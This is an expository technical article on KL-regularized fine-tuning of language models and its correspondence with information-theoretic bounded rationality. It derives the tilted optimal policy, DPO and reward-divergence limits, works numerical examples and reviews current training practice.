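# The reference model as a default policy: KL-regularized fine-tuning of language models and information-constrained decision theory

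## Background: the KL penalty in fine-tuning and the bounded decision-maker

KL-regularized fine-tuning trains a language model to earn a reward while keeping it close to an earlier version of itself. The training objective is the reward for the model's answers minus a penalty that grows as its behaviour diverges from the earlier version's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Decision theorists use the same formula in information-theoretic bounded rationality, a theory of agents with limited resources for deliberation. There it describes someone who starts with certain habits of choice and must use some of those resources to obtain the information needed to depart from them.

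### Language models, reward models and the training loop

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The product of these probabilities along a sequence is the probability of the whole sequence. Given a prompt x, the model defines a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y. For example, the prompt might be a news article and the response a summary of it. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, call such a distribution a policy, with the whole response as the action.

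Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, but not which of its many plausible responses people would prefer. To supply that information, developers train a second network, the reward model, which assigns a number to each prompt and response. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed people four responses to the same prompt and asked them to pick the best. They then fitted the reward r to give the chosen response y_b a high probability, exp r(x,y_b) / Σ exp r(x,y_i). They asked for comparisons because people had struggled to give consistent absolute scores in early experiments. They also rescaled r to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's own outputs. Without a fixed scale for the reward, the size of a penalty subtracted from it would mean little.

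Training then repeats a loop in which the model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Ziegler and colleagues ran this loop for two million responses. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a newer variant, an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known answer, replaces the reward model. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses one objective for both, since only the source of the reward r differs.

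### The objective and the KL divergence

A policy trained on a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of an earlier model, the reference model π_ref, and maximize

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π || π_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts from the training set and responses from the current policy π. The reference model is most often the instruction-tuned model with which this stage of training begins, according to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, though it can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. The penalty coefficient β is the amount of reward given up per unit of divergence. For a single prompt, the divergence is

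KL(π || π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, with the average taken over the new policy's responses. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a prompt admits only two responses, A and B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. Training moves A to 0.9. The divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. It is not a true distance, because exchanging the two distributions changes it to 0.511 nats. The divergence is much larger when training shifts probability toward responses to which the reference model assigns low probability. If the reference model gave A a probability of 0.01, moving A to 0.5 would produce a divergence of 1.61 nats, and if it gave A a probability of zero, any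 use of A would make the divergence infinite.

Now let A earn a reward of 1 and B nothing. Under the reference model the objective is worth 0.5. With β = 1, raising A to 0.9 yields 0.9 − 0.368 = 0.532, a meagre gain, and choosing A with certainty yields 1 − 0.693 = 0.307, which is worse than no training at all. With β = 0.1 the same two policies are worth 0.863 and 0.931, and near-certainty pays. (The exact optimum for any β is a reweighted copy of the reference model.)

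Developers estimate the divergence because they can't sum over every possible response to a prompt. They sample a response from the model in training, compute its log-probability under that model and under the reference model, and subtract the second from the first. Log-probabilities add up along a sequence, so developers can apply the penalty at each token, while they usually give the reward only at the end of the response.

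The divergence from the reference model can be large. Ziegler and colleagues trained models on two tasks that involved continuing a passage of fiction by up to 24 tokens. They adjusted β during training until the KL divergence settled at a target, which was 6 nats when raters wanted vivid description and 10 nats when they wanted positive sentiment. At 10 nats, responses sampled from the fine-tuned model are, in geometric mean, about 22,000 times as probable under that model as under the reference model. For summarization, they instead fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

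"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" gives several reasons for the KL penalty. The penalty rewards variety and keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are still valid. In the style tasks, it also defines part of the task, because raters judged only the style and the researchers relied on the reference model to keep the text coherent and on topic. None of these reasons concerns the effort of deliberation.

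### The bounded decision-maker

Decision theorists start with the effort of making a choice. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) gives the example of a person with savings to invest. She can read up on the options and ask at the bank, but she loses returns in the meantime, so at some point she has to weigh the quality of the choice against the effort and lost returns of searching longer.

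Their model treats deliberation as a change of probabilities. Before thinking, the agent would pick option y with probability q(y), the default policy. After thinking, she picks it with probability p(y). Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, define a bounded decision problem by four things: a finite set of options, a utility U(y) for each, the default policy q, and a number that fixes the exchange rate between utility and information. The agent chooses p to maximize

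Σ_y p(y) U(y) − β Σ_y p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)].

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the KL divergence of p from q, which Ortega and colleagues call the information cost. A uniform q describes an agent with no initial leanings. The theory rests on the strong assumption, which they state explicitly, that a single exchange rate, β, captures every limit on the agent's thinking. It therefore doesn't distinguish an agent short of time from one short of memory if both have the same β.

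Expected-utility maximization, the standard theory of rational choice, has no KL penalty. The agent weighs the possible outcomes of each option by their probabilities and takes the option with the highest average utility. Since this objective is linear in the choice probabilities, some single option always attains the maximum, and randomizing never improves on it. Neither prior habits nor the effort of finding the best option affects the choice. Ortega and colleagues illustrate why that effort matters with a search for the longest straw. One can measure every straw in a handful, but with an enormous unsorted heap there is no obvious improvement on drawing straws at random until one is long enough. The bounded agent's objective has a unique maximizer, which generally spreads its probability over several options, and two agents with the same utilities but different defaults will choose differently.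 As the penalty weight β shrinks toward zero, the agent settles on the best option, as in the standard theory, provided that the default gave it some chance. As β grows without bound, the agent's choice probabilities approach the default.

### The two problems side by side

| Fine-tuning a language model | Bounded decision-making |
|---|---|
| prompt x | context, the situation that calls for a choice |
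| response y | option y |
| reward r(x,y) | utility U(y) in that context |
| reference model π_ref | default policy q |
| fine-tuned policy π | choice probabilities after deliberation, p |
| KL penalty | information cost |
| penalty coefficient β: reward given up per nat | price of information β: utility given up per nat |

Each prompt poses its own decision problem, and fine-tuning tackles all of them at once with a single set of parameters.

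In both columns, a large β means that divergence is penalized heavily and the policy stays near its starting point. Notation varies across the literature. The α in Ortega and Braun (2011) and the β in *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (2026) are the same as the table's β. The α in Ortega and colleagues (2015) and the κ in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) are its reciprocal, and so is the β in Ortega and Braun's *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012). An infinite β therefore describes a perfect maximizer in the 2012 paper, but a model that training cannot move in the table.

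### A short history

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the formula to work on optimal control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. Language-model fine-tuning and information-constrained decision theory adopted it later, each for its own reasons.

In their 2012 paper, Ortega and Braun looked to physics for a principled measure of the cost of deciding. A molecule moves freely in a box until a piston confines it to a fraction p of the volume. At constant temperature, the work required is proportional to −log p, which is also the information gained by learning that the molecule is in that part of the box. They then argued from axioms that if the cost of a change depends only on probabilities, adds up over successive steps and rises as the target becomes less probable, it must be logarithmic, and the KL term follows from this.

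The formula entered fine-tuning through work on music generation. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) started with a neural network that had learned from data to continue melodies, but whose tunes wandered. They wanted to reward it for obeying rules of music theory without erasing what it had learned, so they kept a fixed copy, which they called the prior policy, and penalized divergence from it. They did the same for a network that generated candidate drug molecules. Their objective divides the reward by a constant c, while the one in the table multiplies the divergence by β, and the two have the same maximizer when c = β. Earlier methods in this family had penalized divergence from a uniform policy or from the policy of the previous training step. Jaques and colleagues instead used a model trained on data as the default, because they distrusted the reward, whose hand-written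 rules capture only part of what makes a melody good.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with rewards learned from human comparisons. After 5,000 comparisons, raters preferred the fine-tuned model's continuations to the original's in 88% of cases for sentiment and 86% for description. The method spread, but Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) remarked in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the motivation for the penalty was "not widely understood". They pointed out that the penalty is needed even with a perfect reward, because without it the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses and the model loses the variety that made it useful. They justified the penalty statistically, treating the reference model as the prior in a Bayesian update.

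### How far current practice keeps the penalty

The penalty remains standard when the reward comes from human preferences. Lambert's textbook describes it as the most popular form of regularization, used in most RLHF implementations as of 2026. The algorithms often optimize approximations of the objective, and implementation details can determine whether the penalty helps. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares ways of estimating the KL term and using it in training. In one set of runs with a four-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic game, training was stable with two configurations but unstable with two others and with no penalty. However, raising β lowered performance in mathematics runs with one of the stable configurations.

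Many developers have dropped the KL term when training reasoning models and agents that use software tools. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model built for coding and agent work, describes removing it from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, also cites Moonshot's Kimi models from K2 to K3, which train with no reference model, and a terminal agent from his own group. For that agent, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the group settled on β = 0. Lambert's explanation is that automatic checks are much harder to exploit than reward models. In long tool-using sessions, the pressing problem is drift between the model in training and the copy that generates its samples, and a penalty on distance from the starting point does not address that drift. *Terminal-RSI* (2026), on agents that operate a computer's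 command line, derives the KL-regularized optimum in an appendix but notes that its own training uses no KL term.

Omitting the KL penalty still does harm when the reward can be exploited. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) trains a model to write descriptions from which a listener can pick out the intended object. Training worked with a penalty coefficient of β = 0.02. Without the penalty, the reward rose higher late in training, but the descriptions shrank to one or two tokens and scored worse on the overall evaluation.

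### The question

The two formulas match term by term, so any theorem about one holds for the other, but the interpretation may not carry over. For the bounded decision-maker, β describes a limitation she can't change, and q describes how she would act without thinking. In fine-tuning, the developer chooses both β and the reference model, and can set β to zero. The penalty applies during training, not when the finished model answers a prompt. Taken literally, a run with β = 0 would describe an agent with no limit on how much information it can process, which is not true of any trained network. The decision-theoretic reading only renames the same quantities unless it explains something about fine-tuned models that the formula leaves unclear, or predicts something that developers could check.

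## The optimal policy is a reweighted reference model

The penalized objective has an exact solution, and a few lines of calculus are enough to find it. Hold one prompt fixed and drop x from the notation. The problem is to choose probabilities π(y) that sum to 1 and maximize

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)].

### Derivation

*Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar, 2025) splits the penalty in two while deriving the solution. The objective is then the average of r(y) + β log π_ref(y), plus β times the entropy of π, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. The reference model therefore acts like a second reward, which is higher for responses to which it assigns higher probability, and the entropy term keeps the policy from putting all its probability on one response.

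To impose the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1, add λ(Σ_y π(y) − 1) to J, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] − β + λ = 0,

and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) × exp(λ/β − 1).

The last factor is the same for every response, so the constraint fixes it. It must equal 1/Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). The result is the tilted policy,

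π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Putting the value of λ back into the derivative gives an equation that the rest of this section uses repeatedly:

r(y) − β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] = β log Z for every response y.

The left side is the reward minus a penalty for making the response more likely than it was in the reference model. At the optimum, this net reward is the same for all responses, because otherwise moving some probability from a response with a lower net reward to one with a higher net reward would improve the objective. We call this equality the log-ratio condition.

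### Uniqueness and the certainty equivalent

A zero derivative doesn't by itself establish a maximum, but the log-ratio condition does. Take any policy π that uses only responses the reference model can produce, and replace r(y) in J(π) by β log [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. The terms in π_ref cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / π*(y)] = β log Z − β KL(π || π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence in the second is zero only when π = π*. So the tilted policy is the only maximizer, and the objective's value there is β log Z.

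In decision theory, this value is the certainty equivalent, which is how much a choice is worth to the agent before it chooses. Ortega and colleagues need it for planning, because an agent that looks several steps ahead must assign a single value to each later decision. The certainty equivalent always lies between the average reward under the default policy and the highest reward available.

The identity also makes it possible to compare fine-tuning methods. Nobody can compute Z for a language model, but Z is the same for every method that uses the same reward, reference model and β. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) therefore compares methods by their reward minus penalty. The method with the higher score is closer to the unknown optimum, as measured by KL(π || π*).

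### An example with three responses

Suppose the reference model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.718 and 7.389, so the weights are 0.700, 0.680 and 0.369. The weights sum to Z = 1.749, and dividing each by Z gives the third row of the table.

| β | A | B | C | mean reward | KL from reference (nats) | certainty equivalent |
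|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (reference model) | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.350 | 0 | 0.350 |
| 10 | 0.675 | 0.266 | 0.059 | 0.384 | 0.002 | 0.367 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 | 0.811 | 0.252 | 0.559 |
| 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.912 | 1.908 | 2.535 | 1.274 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 2.993 | 1.700 |
| approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.996 | 2 |

At β = 1, the optimal policy still makes the worst response the most likely one. Always answering C would score lower, with a reward of 2 and a penalty of 2.996, for a total of −0.996. The identity also holds for the untrained model. Its objective, 0.350, and its divergence from the optimum, KL(π_ref || π*) = 0.209, add up to the certainty equivalent of 0.559.

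When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the optimum is approximately π_ref(y) [1 + (r(y) − r̄)/β], where r̄ is the reference model's mean reward. Each response's probability changes by a fraction proportional to the difference between its reward and the mean. When β is small, a response whose reward is Δ below the best is downweighted by a factor of exp(−Δ/β) relative to the best response. In the example, as β shrinks and C's probability approaches 1, the divergence levels off at −log 0.05 = 2.996 nats. β times the divergence therefore goes to zero, so the certainty equivalent rises to the full reward of 2.

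### What the optimum inherits from the reference model

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β).

The odds between two responses depend on their reference odds and their difference in reward, and on nothing else.

At every positive β, the optimal policy gives a response nonzero probability exactly when the reference model does, whatever the reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a generator trained this way "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". That is true of the exact optimum, but the guarantee is weak because the probability can be tiny. At β = 0.1 in the table, A still has a probability of about 3 in 100 million, so users would almost never see it.

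Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so the optimal policy can favour responses that the reference model would almost never write, if their reward is high enough. A response that is a million times less likely than another under the reference model becomes equally likely under the optimal policy when its reward is higher by β log 1,000,000, or 13.8β. At the β of 0.1 that Ziegler and colleagues used for news articles, a lead of 1.4 standard deviations would have been enough. But a training run must first find such responses by sampling.

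If two responses have the same reward, their relative odds are the same under the optimal policy as under the reference model. A pass-or-fail reward therefore raises the total probability of correct answers without changing their proportions relative to one another. For example, if the reference model is right 20% of the time, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and β = 0.5, then the optimal policy is right about 65% of the time. A proof method used in a tenth of the reference model's correct answers is still used in a tenth of the optimal policy's correct answers.

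Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, contrast this with self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that has seen a correct answer guides the model's own attempts. Even the optimum of self-distillation can favour correct answers that resemble the ones shown. They simulated a choice among 100 actions, where two separate blocks of 25 earned a reward. Reinforcement learning with any positive KL penalty covered both blocks, while self-distillation concentrated on the one that the starting policy slightly favoured. Language models trained by reinforcement learning do lose variety, but Nicolicioiu and colleagues attribute the loss to the optimization process, because the optimum preserves variety.

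The reward and β enter the formula only as r/β, so doubling every reward and doubling β leaves the policy unchanged. This means an observer can't tell how strong a decision-maker's preferences are from her choices alone, because someone with strong preferences who finds deliberation difficult can behave the same way as someone with weak preferences who finds it easy.

### Recovering the reward from the policy

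The log-ratio condition also works in reverse. Given the optimal policy and the reference model, it yields the reward:

r(x,y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built a training method, DPO, on this step. The obstacle is Z(x), a sum over all possible responses. They got around it by looking at how reward models learn. With only two responses to compare, the formula that Ziegler and colleagues fitted to human choices becomes the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer response y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Only the difference between two rewards matters, and β log Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains is a loss for each comparison between a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l:

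−log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Minimizing this loss trains the policy directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The update is large when the model ranks the pair incorrectly and small when it ranks them correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model produce degenerate text.

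Because Z(x) has cancelled, the comparisons leave one constant per prompt undetermined. In the three-response example at β = 1, the log-ratios are −0.559 for A, 0.441 for B and 1.441 for C. These are the true rewards 0, 1 and 2, each lowered by the certainty equivalent. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and under mild assumptions every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β log(π/π_ref). So a DPO-trained model's implicit reward can be used to rank two answers to one question, but not to compare how well the model answers different questions.

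The policy also does not determine the scale of the reward, only the ratio r/β. In DPO, the preference data fix the scale, because under the Bradley–Terry model a reward difference of 1 corresponds to a preference probability of 73%.

The inversion creates a difficulty for the decision-theoretic reading, because any fine-tuned model, however badly trained, is the exact optimum for the reward β log(π/π_ref). Ortega and colleagues concede in a footnote that, for any policy, one can construct an objective that the policy optimizes. Describing a fine-tuned model as a bounded-rational agent is therefore testable only if the reward is specified independently of the model's policy. Given such a reward, the formula predicts how much reward can be achieved at a given divergence from the reference model.

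### Reward against divergence

As β falls from infinity toward zero, the tilted policy moves away from the reference model, and its mean reward R and its divergence K both rise. Plotting R against K gives a trade-off curve, and its slope follows from two facts used in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). Write t for 1/β. The derivative of log Z with respect to t is the mean reward R, and the divergence is K = tR − log Z. Differentiating the second expression gives

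dK/dt = R + t dR/dt − R = t dR/dt, and therefore dR/dK = 1/t = β.

At the optimum, a small increase in divergence raises the mean reward by β per nat, which equals the penalty per nat. β falls as the divergence grows, so each additional nat adds less reward than the one before. Between β = 1 and β = 0.25 in the example, the mean reward rises by 1.097 and the divergence by 2.283 nats. The average gain is 0.48 per nat, which lies between the slopes of 1 and 0.25 at the two endpoints.

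No policy lies above the curve, because the identity for J implies that E_π[r] ≤ β log Z + β KL(π || π_ref) for every policy π, with equality for the tilted policy. A developer who sets a limit on the divergence instead of choosing β gets the same family of policies. Mroueh (2024) notes in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that β is then the Lagrange multiplier of the limit.

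The curve has a simple form when the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Multiplying the normal density by exp(r/β) moves its mean up by σ²/β and leaves its width alone. The divergence between two normal distributions of equal width is the squared shift divided by 2σ², which here is σ²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

gain in mean reward = σ √(2 KL).

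A gain of one standard deviation requires a divergence of 0.5 nats, two require 2 nats, and three require 4.5 nats. By this formula, the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for positive sentiment would produce a gain of at most about 4.5 standard deviations. The penalty at the optimum, β times the divergence, is σ²/(2β), or half the gain.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) observed a square-root relation of this kind in experiments before anyone had derived it for language models. They trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. During training, the reward model's score rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. When all the models trained against the same reward model, their lines were roughly parallel. Bai and colleagues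 guessed that the line might be an upper limit on the reward for a given divergence. Later that year, Korbak and colleagues listed the relation among the regularities that their account of the KL penalty did not yet explain.

Mroueh confirmed part of the guess by proving that the gain cannot exceed σ√(2 KL) when the reference model's rewards have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. No training algorithm can exceed this limit, because it depends only on the rewards of the reference model's own responses. If the tails are somewhat heavier, the limit gains an extra term proportional to the KL divergence, because excellent responses, though still rare, are then common enough to be worth moving toward.

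*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a short proof that the gain is at most σ√(2 KL) when rewards are normally distributed. For any t > 0, the inequality for E_π[r] above, with β = 1/t, bounds the gain by KL/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2 KL)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 KL).

The σ in the limit sometimes has to be larger than the standard deviation of the rewards. In the three-response example, the standard deviation is 0.572. Using it as σ gives a limit of 0.406 on the gain at a divergence of 0.252 nats, but the actual gain is 0.461. The standard deviation is too small here because the one good response is rare, which gives the rewards a long upper tail.

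No run can be above the line with slope σ√2, but a run could be well below it and still be straight, so the limit alone does not explain the straight lines. Bai and colleagues proposed an explanation that does not require the policy to be optimal. Near the starting point, the reward changes in proportion to the change in the policy, while the divergence grows with the square of that change. Almost any smooth path away from an unoptimized model therefore begins as a straight line when reward is plotted against the square root of the divergence. Their argument assumes small changes, but the divergences they report reach tens of nats per response. It may still hold if the change at each token is small.

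The shape of the curve is therefore weak evidence that training finds the tilted policy, and the slope is a better test. If rewards are normally distributed, a run that finds the optimum should gain 1.41σ for each unit of √KL, and σ can be estimated from the scores of samples from the reference model.

Aouad and colleagues recovered the square-root form in recent experiments, using scores from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They studied exponential reweighting and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. They found that the idealized curve describes real score distributions well, but they also found a second ceiling, set by the amount of preference data used to learn the reward.

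### What a trained network reaches

The tilted policy specifies a probability for every possible response to every prompt. A network has to approximate these probabilities with one set of parameters, learned from a limited number of samples, and there is good evidence that it falls short. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same amount of optimization. They also found that adding a KL penalty raised the reward model's score at a given divergence. The runs without a penalty must therefore have been below the ideal curve, which gives the highest possible score at each divergence.

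Simple sampling comes much closer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* analyses a variant of best-of-n that draws a random number of samples. This variant's divergence exceeds that of the matching tilted policy by at most 0.007 nats.

Training algorithms differ in how they approach the optimum. The standard approach adjusts the network to increase J. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, instead fits the log-ratio condition directly, in a method called KLPO. It is meant for training in which older copies of a model generate responses while the newest copy learns, and it uses the copy that generated a response as the reference model. For each response, KLPO computes

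β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − r(x,y) + β log Z(x),

which is zero for all responses exactly when π = π*. It then adjusts the network to make the squares of these residuals small, as in ordinary least-squares regression. Reinforcement learning on old samples normally has to weight each one by π/π_ref, a ratio that can become extreme for long responses. KLPO's update has no such weight, since the ratio appears only inside a logarithm.

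The unknown β log Z(x) is the regression's intercept, and KLPO estimates it along with the policy. For a given network, the best-fitting intercept is the mean reward of the reference model's responses plus β KL(π_ref || π). In the three-response example at β = 1, the intercept starts at 0.350, when the network equals the reference model. If the fit succeeds, it ends at 0.350 + 0.209 = 0.559, the certainty equivalent. Fitting an intercept for each prompt requires at least two responses to that prompt, because with only one, the intercept absorbs the whole residual and leaves no training signal. Comparing two responses cancels the intercept, as it cancels Z(x) in DPO.

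If some setting of the network's parameters reproduces π* exactly, minimizing the squared residuals and maximizing J lead to the same policy. Otherwise they lead to different approximations of π*. Maximizing J minimizes KL(π || π*), which averages the log-ratio of π to π* over the trained model's own responses. The regression averages the square of that log-ratio over the reference model's responses, so a large error on a response that the reference model seldom produces adds little to the loss, even if that response is likely under π*. Zhang's paper is theoretical and leaves large-scale tests to future work, so the size of this difference in a full-scale language model is still unknown.

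Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, compared the effect of training an actual model with the tilted formula. They had Qwen3.5-9B choose the next step in two small planning tasks, with eight and twelve states. With so few options, they could estimate the choice probabilities from 4,096 samples per state. The predicted and measured changes in probability had correlations of 0.76 and 0.89.

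To make these predictions, however, Song and Zhu had to replace the nominal β with a larger one. If two policies are both exact optima for the same reward and reference model, the difference in their mean rewards times the difference in 1/β equals the sum of the KL divergences between them in both directions. The trained models deviated from this equality by a roughly constant factor, as if β had been 3.04 times its nominal value in one task and 3.45 times in the other. Since Song and Zhu estimated these factors from the same runs, the correlations are better evidence for the pattern of the changes than for their size.

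The effective β can exceed the nominal one by much more. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001 and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary. If their scores had a standard deviation of 1 under the initial policy, the normal-distribution formula would place the optimum 500,000 nats from that policy, but their runs typically stayed below 100 nats. A tilted policy within 100 nats would have a β of at least 0.07, seventy times the nominal value.

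These models stayed near their starting point mostly because training ended. Nicolicioiu and colleagues observe the same about runs with no KL term, which usually stay close to the reference model because developers stop them before they converge. So if a trained model's policy has the tilted form at all, the β that fits its behaviour depends on how long and how well it was trained, as well as on the penalty the developer chose.

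## What cost the KL penalty could stand for

In the theory of bounded decision-making, the KL term is a cost of thinking. Ortega and colleagues derive it from an argument about search, and its steps show what kind of cost it could be.

### Why an agent can't charge itself for thinking

Ortega and colleagues conclude that no agent can fully account for its own resources of deliberation, though it may still reason about them in part. If finding the policy with the highest utility U is too hard, an agent could maximize U − C instead, where C is the cost of evaluating a policy, such as computing time. But U − C is just another utility function, and maximizing it exactly is another task for a perfectly rational agent. That task has its own cost C′, which U − C omits. Including C′ creates a third task, and so on without end, with each task typically harder than the one before.

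Their solution is to remove the cost from the agent's own objective. The agent tries to maximize only U, but at a moment it can't foresee, it runs out of resources and has to act on whatever policy it has reached. An observer who sees only the result can describe it as the deliberate optimum of U − C, so the penalty is part of the observer's description. Formally, the agent solves a series of problems U − C₁, U − C₂ and so on, ordered by rising penalty, and has to stop at one that was fixed in advance but is unknown to it.

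In fine-tuning, the developer writes the penalty into the objective, and the training algorithm computes it. There is no regress, because the developer sets the penalty's weight from outside the model. The penalty adds computation rather than saving effort, because the reference model also has to score the sampled responses.

### Why the cost is a logarithm

Ortega and colleagues picture deliberation as a search through a large, unstructured domain. The agent draws points at random from a region B, which represents its prior knowledge, until one lands in a target region A inside B. If A fills a fraction p of B, the search takes 1/p draws on average.

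They then impose three conditions on the cost of a search. It must be a continuous function f of p alone. It must be higher for smaller p. And it must add up over stages, so that narrowing the domain to an intermediate region and then to the target costs the same as going to the target directly. Since two successive narrowings multiply the fractions, the last condition requires

f(pq) = f(p) + f(q).

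If we write p as exp(−s), the condition means that the cost of s + t is the cost of s plus the cost of t. The only continuous functions with this property are proportional to s, so f(p) = −β log p, where β is positive because rarer targets have a higher cost. Since the expected number of draws E[N] is 1/p, the cost is β log E[N].

Additivity is the condition that matters most here. The expected number of draws, 1/p, satisfies the other two conditions but not this one. If a target fills a thousandth of the domain, finding it takes 1,000 draws on average. An agent that could narrow the domain to a tenth three times, sampling only from what was left each time, would need an average of 30. Ortega and Braun used the same condition in 2012 for costs measured in "dollars, time or any arbitrary scale of effort", but time spent on blind sampling isn't additive.

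Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations that Reduce Uncertainty*, require only that the cost rise whenever the agent's choice becomes less uncertain relative to its default. Many functions meet this requirement, including every sum Σ q(y) f(p(y)/q(y)) in which f is strictly convex and f(1) = 0. For costs of this form, splitting a decision into stages can lower the total but never raise it. The total always stays the same only if the cost is a multiple of the KL divergence. They therefore suggest that KL may describe the minimum cost of a decision. The actual cost would then depend on how the agent searches. For example, four yes-or-no questions are enough to find one item in a sorted list of 16, which matches a KL of log 16, or 4 bits (2.77 nats). Blind sampling would take 16 draws on average.

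To get from regions to choices, Ortega and colleagues divide the domain among the options, so that option y occupies a share q(y) of B. The target region covers part of each option's territory, and a point that lands in it belongs to option y with probability p(y). The total cost then splits into two parts,

β log E[N] = Σ_y p(y) c(y) + β KL(p || q),

where c(y) is the cost of hitting the target within the territory of y. They define the utility of y as a constant minus c(y). Minimizing the total search cost is then the same as maximizing expected utility minus β times the divergence.

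This definition makes utility and information exchangeable. A reward model's score summarizes what human raters prefer, so it has no such definition. The derivation therefore applies to fine-tuning only if some search procedure turns differences in reward into differences in search cost.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling is such a procedure. The agent draws an option y from its default and accepts it with probability exp([U(y) − U_max]/β), where U_max is the highest utility available. It repeats this until it accepts an option, which is an exact sample from the tilted policy. For Ortega and colleagues, acting optimally under an information cost means taking one random sample from this policy. Always picking its most probable option would violate the constraint.

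In the three-response example at β = 1, the sampler accepts A with probability 0.135, B with probability 0.368 and C with probability 1. Averaged over the reference probabilities, the acceptance rate is 23.7%, so the search takes 4.2 draws on average. At β = 0.25, the sampler almost always rejects A and B, and the average rises to 18.2 draws.

| β | expected draws | log of expected draws | KL (nats) | exp(KL) |
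|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.163 | 0.002 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 1.441 | 0.252 | 1.3 |
| 0.25 | 18.2 | 2.904 | 2.535 | 12.6 |
| approaching 0 | 20 | 2.996 | 2.996 | 20 |

The logarithm of the expected draws is the largest log-ratio between the tilted policy and the reference model, which here belongs to C. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio, so it is smaller unless every response that the new policy uses has the same ratio. The decomposition above gives the difference:

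log E[N] = KL + (r_max − mean reward)/β.

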